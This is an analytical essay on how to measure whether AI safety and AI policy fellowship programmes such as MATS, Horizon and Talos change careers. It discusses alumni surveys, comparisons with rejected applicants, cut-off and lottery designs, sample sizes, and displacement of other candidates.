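A selective programme looks for people who are likely to succeed, and many of them would probably succeed without it. The technical programme MATS had some 2,200 applicants in 2026 and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tests how far fellows' later success depends on what they bring to the programme. For each of four cohorts, a statistical model used application data to predict which fellows would go on to publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the model would identify the one who published about three times in four.

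MATS built and tested each model on the same small group, so the models would probably do worse on new fellows. Everyone in the data had attended MATS, so the exercise can't show how much the programme helped. But it suggests that some of the fellows who did well could have been identified before they arrived.

Selection is far from perfect. MATS found that application data explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. Some rejected applicants must therefore be much like those who got in, so evaluators want to compare the two groups.

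Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so the organisers never learn which of the participants' later steps the course caused. Someone who spends evenings applying for policy fellowships will probably try another route into the field if they don't get one.

One of MATS's leaders draws a more favourable conclusion from its selectivity. MATS offers less pay and prestige than a full-time job at an established AI safety organisation, so its strongest applicants would presumably have taken such a job if they could. That is a fair inference about their options when they accept, but someone without a job offer in June may have one by December. The argument is also weaker for Horizon, which pays its mid-level fellows $130,000 a year, because a scientist might well prefer that to a permanent job with lower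 pay.

### Asking people in the field what influenced them

To find out what changes careers, Coefficient Giving surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In response to an open-ended question in 2023, 329 people listed the four most important influences on their careers. Their answers ranged from a partner to natural curiosity, but 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding.

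| Influence | Share who named it in their top four | People |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and rationality | 11% | 37 |
| MATS (technical) | 2% | 6 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals online course | 2% | 5 |

Respondents did not commonly name any policy placement fellowship as an influence. This is weak evidence against the fellowships, because Horizon's first class did not start until 2022 and only a minority of respondents had attended any given fellowship. For example, the six people who named MATS are 2% of the whole survey, but if only 30 respondents had attended MATS, they would be a fifth of those who could have named it.

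The more serious flaw is that Coefficient Giving surveyed only people who had entered the field or were likely to. Suppose 1,000 students with an interest in AI policy join a university group, and 40 of them later enter the field. Another 1,000 equally interested students have no group to join, and 30 of them enter the field. A survey of all 70 could find that 57% considered the group a major influence, although it had added only ten people. The surveyors would have to track down the 1,930 students who went elsewhere to discover that.

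Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) acknowledged this problem when it published findings from the 2020 survey, which Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes as "primarily data about success stories". Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited people whose careers they expected to do unusual amounts of good. Rose notes that some of those advisers worked at organisations that respondents then had to assess. Of 242 people invited, 217 replied, and each could receive $200 or have it donated. This response rate largely removes the worry about missing replies, but the results still leave out people who were never invited.

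The 2020 questions did include a rough baseline. Open Philanthropy asked what had raised people's expected impact above that of comparable people, such as their siblings or school friends. It also planned to ask whether, without a given influence, something else would have had a similar effect. But all four measures of impact it published are based on how often people named an influence or how strongly they rated it, not on those answers.

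The results also depended on how the questions were asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw it on a list of organisations, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% named one organisation among the most important influences on their lives, but later ranked one they hadn't named above it. Open Philanthropy suspected that people who are asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes say whether they like it instead. Respondents were also answering a major funder that knew their names.

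The surveys still make it unlikely that these programmes have no effect, because so many people independently thought of them. They also show how several programmes can contribute to one career. Catherine, whose history Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team collected separately, found 80,000 Hours online before university and then joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, where someone told her to apply to ERA. She went on to GovAI's fellowship, which she found even more helpful, and became interested in AI governance.

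If Catherine needed both fellowships, ERA and GovAI can each correctly claim that she would not have made the move without its fellowship. If either fellowship alone would have been enough, neither programme can claim this. Adding up the programmes' separate effects could therefore give a figure well above or below the total number of people they moved.

### What participants say about their own programme

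A programme can also ask its alumni what they would have done without it, including those who left the field, if they are willing to reply. In the 2024 survey of alumni of MATS, a technical programme, utilistrutil found that 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Combining those answers makes the figure hard to interpret, since "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, and some alumni could presumably have written one without a fellowship.

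The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. They may have been committed enough to enter the field anyway, or they may have badly wanted a mentor and had no other way to get one.

MATS asked the scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done instead. They could give several answers, and 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% named the same research with a mentor, and 21% named a job at a technology company outside alignment. So for many of them, the alternative was similar work with less support. But the question covered only one winter, and a scholar who would have spent it at a technology company could still have moved into AI safety the following year.

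For policy fellowships, the most direct evidence comes from Founders Pledge, which interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows. All felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. This is encouraging, but a fellow who had already applied for an AAAS fellowship and chose Horizon because it paid better could say the same. The current fellows were also still benefiting from the programme. Founders Pledge gives neither the number of interviews nor how it chose the fellows. A list of the other jobs and fellowships each fellow had applied for that year would have been more informative than their general opinion of Horizon.

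### The AI Safety Camp review

AI Safety Camp, a technical programme, puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned a review from the consultancy Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) tried to estimate how many participants became researchers because of the camp. The team surveyed past participants and also traced the careers of 101 people from three camps, so the review did not rely only on those who chose to reply.

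| What the reviewers counted | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had written something about AI or AI safety | 67 of 101 | 66% |
| Had no AI publications before the camp but at least one afterwards | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| Of those 21, had little relevant research experience before and plausibly changed career | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Said in the survey that the camp was pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| The same four, assuming that nobody who didn't reply changed career because of the camp | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

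They concluded with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The camp's organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on roughly 100 participants. These ranges imply a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 for each additional researcher.

In the survey, 17 of the 24 respondents (71%) worked on AI safety or had side projects in it, almost the same as Talos's 70%. Only four of them called the camp pivotal, while eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. A programme could therefore have a rate of around 70% even if its effect was small. Talos's effect could be much larger, because a six-month paid placement is a bigger intervention than a few weeks on a research team.

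The 8% is also a judgement. Holton and Yagudin point out that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of those eight might have become researchers anyway. Their method could also miss experienced researchers whom the camp persuaded to switch subjects, and people who work in the field without publishing. The method would work particularly badly for congressional staff, whose most useful work may be a private memo.

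Arb also had a conflict of interest. Two of its directors had attended the camp, and the camp's organisers commented on a draft. The review presents one of those directors, Gavin Leech, as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Sam Holton, who led the investigation, had expected to find hardly anyone whose career had really changed, and was surprised to find several clear cases. Despite its flaws, the review shows how the headline figure shrinks as the test gets stricter.

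Holton later warned against comparing the camp's cost per researcher with that of MATS, another technical programme, because many people go from the camp to MATS. The same caution applies to policy programmes. A BlueDot course might look much cheaper per career move than GovAI's fellowship, but some BlueDot graduates may need the fellowship before anyone will hire them.

### Getting there sooner

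A programme may help a fellow reach an AI policy job sooner, even if they would have reached one anyway. This is called acceleration, and evaluators can easily misjudge it if they check on only one date. Suppose that 70% of fellows have relevant jobs after one year, when 40% would have without the programme, but that after three years the share would be 70% either way. An evaluator who checked after one year would report an effect of 30 percentage points, and one who checked after three years would report none.

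Counting years of work avoids this problem. In the example of 50 fellows, the ten extra people might each stay in the field for four years, which adds 40 years of work. If the other 25 fellows in relevant jobs each started a year sooner because of the programme, that adds 25 more. The €2.5 million then buys 65 years of work at about €38,000 each, and more than a third of the benefit comes from people the formula leaves out.

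A programme can also delay a participant's move into policy work. Someone who turns down a permanent analyst's job for a three-month fellowship, and then spends six months looking for another job, starts later than they would have. A Horizon fellow risks less delay because the placement is itself policy work.

One of MATS's leaders describes speed as its main aim, ahead of getting people hired who would never have been hired otherwise. utilistrutil reports that in the 2024 survey, 10% of the technical programme's alumni said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Publishing sooner does not necessarily speed up a career, however. The answers can also be hard to reconcile. One person who had organised two conferences ticked that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six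 months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. Perhaps the answers differed between the two conferences.

The evidence for policy careers is mostly individual accounts. One GovAI alumnus, who later made grants in the field, says they "probably would've eventually found [their] way into AI governance work regardless", but credits the fellowship and a career grant from Coefficient Giving with making them useful much faster. That benefit is believable, though more modest than creating a career that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The sooner the important decisions about AI come, the more a head start is worth.

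Programmes may help people enter the field sooner partly by making them easier to hire. In a 2025 survey by MATS, a technical programme, 32 alumni said it had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a reference from their mentor. Better skills improve someone's work, but a stronger CV or a reference may mainly help them get a job ahead of another candidate. In that case, the field as a whole may not gain the time that the fellow saves.

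### What does a return of 5,500 times mean?

Funders also use models to estimate what a career programme is worth. Coefficient Giving has a separate fund for effective giving and careers, which mostly supports work outside AI. In its first open call for careers organisations, it received 474 applications and awarded $13.1 million to 28 organisations. It estimated an average return of roughly 5,500 times the money, weighted by grant size.

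The return of 5,500 is an estimate of social benefit, not financial profit. Coefficient Giving measures benefits in units equal to the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so $1 is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500 a year. A return of 5,500 therefore means that a $1 grant does as much good as giving a total of $5,500 to people who earn $50,000 a year, or about $55 to people who earn $500.

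Open Philanthropy had required a return of slightly over 2,000 from grants in global health and wellbeing, and the average careers grant looks excellent by that standard. But a model of this kind depends on estimates of how many career moves a programme produces, what share of them would not have happened otherwise, and how much good each one does, and the announcement includes none of these figures.

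Suppose the models assumed that half of the moves would not have happened without the programmes. If the true share were a fifth, the average return would drop to 2,200, barely above the old threshold. The value of a move is just as uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) lists how much to value different types of career shift as an open question. Using a single figure for a "career change" would count a new junior researcher the same as a new deputy minister.

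Coefficient Giving calls the estimates "early and uncertain", and they cover only about 85% of the grants. It also found that applicants monitored their results in very different ways, and it is considering common standards. Months earlier, it had misjudged the field when it estimated a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications.

The rough model may not rank grants correctly, because it is unlikely to overestimate all of them by the same factor. A programme for students and one for serving officials would have very different baselines. The 5,500 also can't be applied to Horizon or Talos, since the fund's largest concentration of grants is in global health and development. Coefficient Giving has made detailed internal studies of the technical programme MATS, according to one of MATS's leaders, but has not published them.

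### Judging Horizon by jobs or by published work

Some donors doubt that the share of alumni in policy jobs is the right number to start from. The disagreement arose in August 2025, after Julian Hazell of Open Philanthropy praised career programmes in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*. Hazell (2025) argued that three months' salary is a small price for a large change in someone's career, and largely credited his own start to such a fellowship. He recommended Horizon to donors with less than $250,000 to give.

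Michael Dickens, who reviews AI safety organisations before making his own donations, was sceptical. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he had listed Horizon under "Would not fund" and GovAI and IAPS among the organisations he might support if he had much more money. He asked Hazell to respond to his earlier criticism of Horizon.

A grantmaker from Open Philanthropy, posting as tlevin, replied in a personal capacity. He thought fellows' public output was a poor measure of almost any career programme. He preferred to look at where fellows worked soon afterwards and how good they were. He considered Horizon's record on the first measure strong. He had spent some time on the second and thought the fellows were good on average, but he had little evidence he could share and admitted that this was not an especially satisfying answer.

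Dickens called the reply reasonable, but said it didn't address his main worry. He was already confident that the fellows were talented and that Horizon could get them into important positions, but he doubted that they would use those positions to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). Their publications at least offered some evidence of what they were trying to achieve.

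The argument resumed later that year when Mikhail Samin claimed, in *Samin's Shortform*, that many people in AI safety hadn't realised that Horizon's people were not focused on existential risk. He later added that some readers had met exceptions. One commenter argued that Horizon doesn't claim to have that focus, and that donors should instead ask how closely the policy expertise it looks for correlates with the results they want. The commenter also doubted that an organisation openly devoted to existential risk could place people as successfully.

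Another commenter cited Dickens's estimate of a 55% chance that Horizon does more harm than good. That is close to even odds, so Dickens seems more doubtful about the programme than firmly opposed to it. He wrote that several people he respected recommended Horizon, but none had given him a compelling reason. He had written to Horizon and got no reply, though he recognised that a reassuring one would not settle much, since he had made it obvious what he hoped to hear.

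Dickens is right that a job title isn't enough for a donor whose only aim is to reduce existential risk. Of two fellows who join a Senate office, one might spend the year on AI safety testing and the other on broadband. The job measure would suit a donor who wants Congress to understand technology better, because that donor could be happy with both fellows' work.

Publications are a better way to judge fellows at think tanks than congressional fellows, whose work mostly stays private. But even a good report on AI chips by a Horizon fellow wouldn't show whether she would have moved into AI policy without the fellowship, because she might have written the same report at GovAI.

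## What would a better study look like?

Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni moved into relevant jobs. It has also rejected many applicants, perhaps thousands in a single round if Mason-Williams remembers correctly, and nobody has published what became of them. Some must have been nearly as strong as the fellows. Talos could find out how many of those now work in AI policy and use them as a comparison group to estimate how many fellows would have entered the field without the programme.

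In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters looked for comparisons of this kind in what 17 AI safety training programmes had published. She is a behavioural scientist who runs impact evaluation at ProVeg International, which promotes plant-based food, and she was new to AI safety. She used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the original page. None of the programmes had published a comparison group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, two set out the weaknesses of their method next to the headline figure, and one gave the full cost of each successful outcome.

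Most of the 17 programmes in the audit train technical researchers. Only Horizon and Talos are mainly about policy, though BlueDot and ERA also cover it. The audit leaves out GovAI, IAPS and the older congressional fellowships.

Kairos, an organisation in the audit that has raised $50 million, runs a mentoring programme for AI safety research and another for people who organise local groups. In what it called a "shallow retrospective", it identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after attending. Kairos expects to accept more than 500 people in one round of the mentoring programme alone, so 80 may be a small share of everyone it has trained. It believes it was the main route into the field for a very large fraction of the 80, but it offers no comparison with similar people who did not attend.

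Thomas-Walters also thought the richest programmes disclosed the least. Her main example was AI Safety Camp, the small technical programme that paid for an outside review. A leader of MATS, a much larger technical programme, replied that the camp had commissioned the review because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded organisations had little reason to do the same. If so, funders could change this fairly easily by asking for comparison groups when they renew grants.

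### Following up rejected applicants

The cheapest study would use old application files. An evaluator could take everyone who reached the final stage of selection for Talos in 2023 and 2024, note what each had done before applying, and look up where each worked 18 months after the decision. The evaluator would then compare fellows with rejected applicants who had similar backgrounds.

Comparing the backgrounds of fellows and rejected applicants matters because their job outcomes can differ even if the programme does nothing. Suppose that 80% of people with policy experience and 40% of people without it end up in relevant jobs, whether or not they do a fellowship. If half the fellows but only a quarter of the rejected applicants have policy experience, 60% of the fellows and 50% of the rejected applicants will end up in relevant jobs, a ten-point gap due entirely to selection.

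An evaluator can correct for experience, which is on the CV, but not for something an interviewer noticed and never wrote down, such as how well a candidate argued. Selectors generally pick the people they expect to do best, so this design tends to overstate the programme's effect. A very small gap would therefore suggest that Talos had little effect. The design could instead understate the effect of a programme that deliberately chose a newcomer like Max Katz over someone who already had a policy career.

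Some rejected applicants go to GovAI or ERA instead, so comparing them with accepted applicants measures Talos's own effect, not the combined effect of all the programmes.

Running such a study would be mostly clerical work. One participant in the debate suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey. Surveying 90 people would cost $4,500, a small fraction of the roughly €50,000 that Talos spends on each fellow. Programmes would need a lawful basis for reusing application data, because applicants supplied it for a selection decision. Thomas-Walters recommends either asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legitimate interest, hiding names during the analysis, and adding a consent box to future application forms.

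### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters would prefer a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the cutoff for admission. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Among those just below the cutoff, the share who later find relevant jobs rises steadily with the score, from 40% at 60 points to 49% at 69. Extending that trend gives 50% at 70 points. If 65% of the people who scored 70 have relevant jobs, the evaluator attributes the extra 15 percentage points to the programme.

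The reasoning is that nothing else changes abruptly at 70. A candidate with 69 points is barely weaker than one with 70, and scores are too imprecise to separate them. A senior researcher once rated the promise of 60 junior technical AI safety researchers, then rated them again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings changed with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

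A cut-off doesn't have to be arbitrary for this design to work, as long as the people just above and just below it are alike. Somebody who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that some cut-offs aren't arbitrary. ML4Good might have room for 25 people but admit only the 15 who meet a fixed standard. Even then, the same person expected little difference between the 15th candidate and the 16th.

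A more serious problem is that the final decision often doesn't depend on a score. The technical programme MATS scored summer 2026 applicants to its largest area of research, experiments on AI models, by weighting research skill at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. About 600 people passed the scoring stage. Mentors then ranked the applicants to their own projects, and about 120 people received offers.

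An evaluator could still compare applicants just above and just below the line at 600, but crossing it gave an applicant only a small chance of a place. If that chance was one in ten, and attending raised someone's chance of a relevant job by 20 percentage points, people just above the line would be only two points more likely to get such a job than people just below it. Detecting a two-point difference takes about a hundred times as many people as detecting a 20-point one.

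Staff can also spoil the comparison by raising a favourite's score from 69 to 70 to get them past the cutoff. Changing criteria also cause problems. A hiring manager from industry described a recruitment round that failed because the panellists had different ideas of a strong candidate, which did not show in their final scores. An evaluator who pooled several years of such scores could be combining the results of quite different tests.

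### Drawing lots

In a lottery, chance alone decides which of the entrants get in. A programme can run one without risking the loss of its best applicants. Horizon, for example, could admit its 20 strongest applicants outright, pick 30 more whom its staff could hardly rank, and draw lots among them for the remaining 15 places. It would then follow all 30 for several years and compare those who got places with those who didn't. One group could still be stronger by chance in a single year, but such differences even out as more people enter the lottery.

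The result would apply only to those near-equal applicants and would include no data on Horizon's 20 strongest. Applicants who lost the draw might join TechCongress instead, as they might after an ordinary rejection. The evaluator would need to analyse everyone in the group the draw put them in, including winners who turned the place down, because dropping them would reintroduce selection bias.

Some participants in the debate thought the idea unfair because one of the best applicants could lose a place by chance at a critical point in their career. Another replied that when rankings are mostly noise, applicants already face an undeclared lottery. This participant suggested stating the rules in advance and giving losers a certificate saying they had been good enough for the draw. That seems a decent compromise for applicants in the middle of the ranking, but hard to defend for a candidate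 everyone agrees is outstanding.

A softer version would assign applicants at random to either GovAI or IAPS. A funder could learn from it which programme does more for similar people, but not whether either one helps them at all.

### How many people would a study need?

Chance differences can easily swamp the effect of a small programme. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual estimate of the number needed in each is

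*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of participants who find relevant jobs and *p*₂ is the share who would without the programme. The 1.96 sets the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With rates of 70% and 50%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90 people per group, which is four to five cohorts of 20.

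A cut-off study has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score, which is hard because everyone admitted scored higher than everyone rejected. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cut-off and outcomes follow a straight-line trend with score, the study needs four times as many people as a randomised trial.

| Share who would find relevant jobs anyway, if 70% of participants do | People per group | Cohorts of 20 | People per group in a cut-off study |
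|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 2 | 160 |
| 50% | 90 | 4 to 5 | 360 |
| 60% | 350 | 18 | 1,400 |
| 65% | 1,370 | 69 | 5,500 |

No AI policy fellowship has close to 360 fellows clustered around a cut-off. Programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters accepts, and the result would be an average that could hide the difference between a good programme and a poor one.

A simple comparison with rejected applicants is feasible. Comparing Talos's 83 alumni with 83 applicants who narrowly missed a place would already give about 77% power to detect a difference between rates of 70% and 50%. Rejected applicants are plentiful, so Talos could follow three for every fellow and raise the power to about 92%, although it would have to include people who came less close to being accepted. If Horizon, Talos and IAPS each filled 15 places a year by lottery, they would have 90 lottery winners after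 two years.

A single cohort of 20 would be too small to study alone, because the study would detect the same difference only about one time in four. A programme would learn almost nothing from a result of "no significant effect", and critics would be wrong to treat that result as failure. Evaluators should publish the range of effects that fits their data.

Even the study with 90 people per group would leave the size of the effect uncertain. If it found rates of exactly 70% and 50%, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about 6 to 34 percentage points. At €50,000 per fellow, each extra person in the field could have cost from about €150,000 to €830,000. Coefficient Giving already judged many of the non-AI career programmes it funds by how many career moves they could produce for their budget. For that purpose, even a rough range would be better than an estimate made without a comparison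 group.

### Deciding what to count before looking

The table in the previous calculation depends on an agreed definition of a relevant job. An evaluator who has seen the results can choose the definition that makes the results look best, perhaps without noticing. Pre-registration prevents this by having the evaluator publicly post the definitions, the date of the check and the planned analysis, with a timestamp, before opening the data.

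One commenter worried that a programme could analyse its data privately with an AI model and share the data only if it liked the result. Registering the study won't prevent this if the programme has already seen its result. A joint study would help, because several programmes would commit to publishing before any of them knew its own result.

Thomas-Walters also wants the people who classify jobs not to know who attended the programme. Somebody who knows that a digital policy adviser was a Talos fellow may be more likely to count the job as AI governance work. LinkedIn profiles often list fellowships, so an assistant would have to delete those lines before the classifiers see the job histories.

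Public job histories also reduce the problem of people who don't answer surveys. Rejected applicants have little reason to reply, and those still interested in the field are probably the most likely to do so. A 2024 study of EAGx, a series of effective altruism conferences, included people who hadn't attended, but a reader pointed out that only about 5% of them had responded. An evaluator with a list of names can search for everyone on it. Clay had no such list and missed fellows who didn't mention their fellowship online. Some officials in national security jobs will still be impossible to find.

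The right date for the follow-up check depends on how long the programme lasts. Thomas-Walters suggested counting who works full-time in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. For a three-month GovAI fellowship, that leaves plenty of time to find a job. But a Horizon fellow who applied in August 2026 and started a 12-month placement in summer 2027 would still be in it, on Horizon's payroll, in spring 2028. Horizon would need a check at around three years and a rule on whether its own placements count.

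Measuring the time to a first relevant job would also show whether a programme gets people into the field sooner. The measurement has to start at the admission decision for everyone, because starting it when the fellowship ends would give fellows a head start of several months. People who still have no relevant job when the study ends should stay in the analysis, recorded as "not yet". If the evaluator dropped them, a group in which only a few people found jobs quickly would look better than one in which nearly everyone found jobs more slowly.

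### What such studies have found elsewhere

Scientific funders have for years compared the people they fund with the applicants they reject. In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) examined successful and unsuccessful applications for US National Institutes of Health fellowships between 1980 and 2000. They estimated that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. They got similar results when they adjusted for differences between applicants and when they used the funding cut-off to compare them. This is encouraging for AI policy programmes, which could make an adjusted comparison much sooner than one based on a cut-off.

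*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands who scored just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. Over the following eight years, those just above it accumulated more than twice as much research funding as those just below, despite nearly identical scores. Part of the gap arose because the unsuccessful applicants stopped applying for other funding. A cut-off study can therefore measure the discouragement of losing along with the benefit of winning. If people Talos rejects give up on AI policy, its fellows will look better by comparison even if the course taught them nothing.

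In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026), Chetty, Fogel and colleagues tested how closely a study of job training without random assignment can match a randomised trial. They used tax records covering all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what trainees would have earned without a programme, and compared their estimates with those from 37 randomised trials. Their typical error was about as large as that of the trials, and 60% smaller than that of older statistical methods.

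AI policy programmes can't copy this method directly, because it depends on detailed work histories for enormous numbers of people, and an evaluator of Talos would have a few hundred CVs. Earnings would also be a poor measure of success for a chip engineer who takes a pay cut to work in the Senate. But Chetty and colleagues found that the programmes that raised earnings most were those that placed more people in jobs in the sector they trained for, and that the gains lasted after people left those first jobs. This gives some support to placement fellowships, though the evidence comes from a very different labour market.

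### Objections from people who run the programmes

The ML4Good assessor also said that a bootcamp of 15 is run mostly for its best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A cut-off study compares the 15th person with the 16th, so even with better data it wouldn't measure the effect on the top three. Another commenter asked about the same problem, and Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so a programme may change more for people near the cut-off.

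Both could be right about different programmes, and neither offered data. The assessor said that nobody admitted near the bottom had gone on to finish near the top. But in the exercise with 60 junior researchers, one of the two strongest had started out below average. If the strongest people are that hard to spot, some of them will be near the cut-off, and a large enough study would include them. Either way, a cut-off study suits a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. Deciding whether the programme should exist at all also requires evidence about the strongest fellows.

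Admitting fellows by lottery would be hard at MATS, a technical programme, because mentors choose the fellows. One of its leaders said that mentors are unpaid, that good ones seem much rarer than good fellows, and that they would be unhappy if MATS made them work with people they didn't want. GovAI would have the same problem if a supervisor had a strong view about whom to take. Horizon could use a lottery at admission without limiting hosts' choices, because hosts choose only among fellows it has already admitted.

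He also thought results would come too late. New organisations, senior jobs and important research typically appear 6 to 18 months after MATS ends, and he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so a weaker cohort would waste top mentors' time when little remains. This is a reasonable argument against a lottery at MATS, but it mostly doesn't apply to a study of past applicants. As Thomas-Walters pointed out, the 18 months have already passed for anyone who applied in 2024, and no mentor has to accept a different fellow.

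He also argued that Coefficient Giving's unpublished evaluations of MATS might be better than an independent one, since judging what helps AI safety takes rare expertise. People who worked in evaluation disagreed. They said that choosing among the grants on offer is different from measuring what a programme changed, and that publication would let other donors and applicants check the reasoning. He later agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable and said he would fund one if he had no conflict of interest. Expertise in AI helps in judging how valuable a job is, but an evaluator without it could still find out whether rejected applicants got similar jobs, given their names and enough time.

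Another commenter said that the programmes obviously work, or at worst do no harm, and should spend the money on a good product manager. But fellowships cost tens of thousands of euros each, so even a programme that changes nothing uses money that could have been spent on something else.

None of the three designs accounts for the candidate who loses a job to a fellow. If that candidate is a rejected applicant in the comparison group, the study will count the loss as part of the programme's benefit.

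### ML4Good's response

ML4Good runs free residential bootcamps for about 20 people at a time. They began as technical training and now include a governance and strategy track. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment gives the survey's response rate, an estimate for the people who didn't reply, the full cost of each outcome and the weaknesses of the method. ML4Good decided on its measures before it surveyed alumni, though not before the bootcamps.

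ML4Good had no comparison group, and said it would aim to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort. Until then, its estimate of its effect rests on alumni's opinions. Thomas-Walters calculated that respondents credited ML4Good with about 53% of their work in AI safety, and she proposed checking this against similar people on the waiting list. If 60% of alumni worked in the field, for example, the self-reports would imply that about 28% of the waiting-list group did too. If the real figure were 50%, alumni would be giving ML4Good far too much credit, and other programmes that rely on such surveys would have some idea of how much to discount their own results.

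ML4Good is well placed to run this study. Carolina Oliveira, who used to work there, said in an interview that a typical bootcamp received 130 to 150 applications, interviewed about 40 people and took about 20. With around 12 bootcamps, it would reject about 240 people a year after interviewing them, more than enough for the simple comparison. However, most would have applied for technical training, so a good result would be weak evidence of whether a year in a Senate office changes a career.

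## Does a placement add anything if someone else would have been hired?

Suppose a Brussels think tank is choosing between Ana and Ben for a job as an AI policy analyst. Ana has just finished a fellowship, and without it she would still be designing chips. The think tank hires her, and the fellowship programme counts her move as a successful transition. But without the fellowship, the think tank would have hired Ben. Displacement is when a participant gets a job that another suitable person would otherwise have had.

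Say that a donor values a year of Ana's work in the post at 100 points and a year of Ben's at 80. Hiring Ana instead of Ben adds 20 points, not 100. Ben will also do something else with his year, and that counts too:

Gain = value of Ana's work in the job − value of Ben's work in the job + value of what Ben does instead

| What Ben does instead | Value to the donor | Gain from the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
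| Leaves AI policy | 0 | 20 |
| Fills a similar post that would have stayed empty | 60 | 80 |
| Lobbies against rules the donor supports | −40 | −20 |

The formula treats Ana's chip design as worth nothing to the donor. If she would have done something useful for AI policy anyway, the donor should subtract the value of that work. The think tank could also choose the weaker candidate. If Ben's work would have been worth 110 points and Ana got the job only because a well-known fellowship stood out on her CV, the donor's money has made things worse.

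Ben may take his next job from a third candidate, who then takes one from a fourth. If the number of jobs stays the same, someone at the end of the chain still goes without one, and the field gains only if the people left in it suit their jobs better. If each move gains 20 points, it takes five moves to gain 100 points, the equivalent of adding one more person like Ana. At Talos's rough figure of €71,000 per move, that would cost €355,000.

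### Jobs that exist only because a programme pays

Now suppose the think tank has no money for an analyst, and Talos spends €20,000 to place Ana there for six months. Ben loses nothing, because there was no job for him to get. Ana's six months of work are worth 50 points. If her colleagues do 10 points less of their own work because they are supervising her, the net gain is 40 points.

Talos Network makes this argument when it tells donors that their money will unlock placements that "otherwise cannot exist". That is plausible for a ministry that refuses staff paid by a single American funder. It is less certain for a think tank that takes free fellows from every cohort and might otherwise have found the money for a junior researcher. In that case Ben has still lost a job, even though it was never advertised. Similarly, a Senate office with one spare desk might have taken a TechCongress fellow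 if Horizon had not offered one.

Even when Talos creates a post, the next person on its list could fill it if Ana didn't. If that person would have done work worth 90 points a year, Ana's contribution is only the difference between the value of her work and those 90 points. This should matter to Ana when she decides whether to apply, but mostly not to a donor deciding whether to pay for the placement, because without the money neither candidate would have the post. The donor should ask what else €20,000 could buy, such as a few more months of an experienced analyst's salary.

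After the six months, Ana has to compete with Ben for a permanent job. Displacement is therefore a bigger problem for transition rates than for placements, since transition rates mostly count jobs that already existed.

### The French job-search trial

The best measurements of displacement come from programmes for unemployed people. In 2007 the French labour ministry began paying private agencies to help young graduates who had gone at least six months without stable work. A caseworker was supposed to meet each graduate every week, look for suitable openings and review their job search. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per graduate, paid in instalments when the graduate enrolled, when they signed a job contract for at least six months, and if they were still employed six months after starting.

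If a trial gives caseworkers to randomly chosen job seekers and compares them with their neighbours, it can make the help look more effective than it is, because the people helped may take jobs their neighbours would otherwise have got. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) avoided this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* by randomising twice. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose who in each area would get an offer. This let them compare people without an offer in areas that had the programme with people in areas that didn't.

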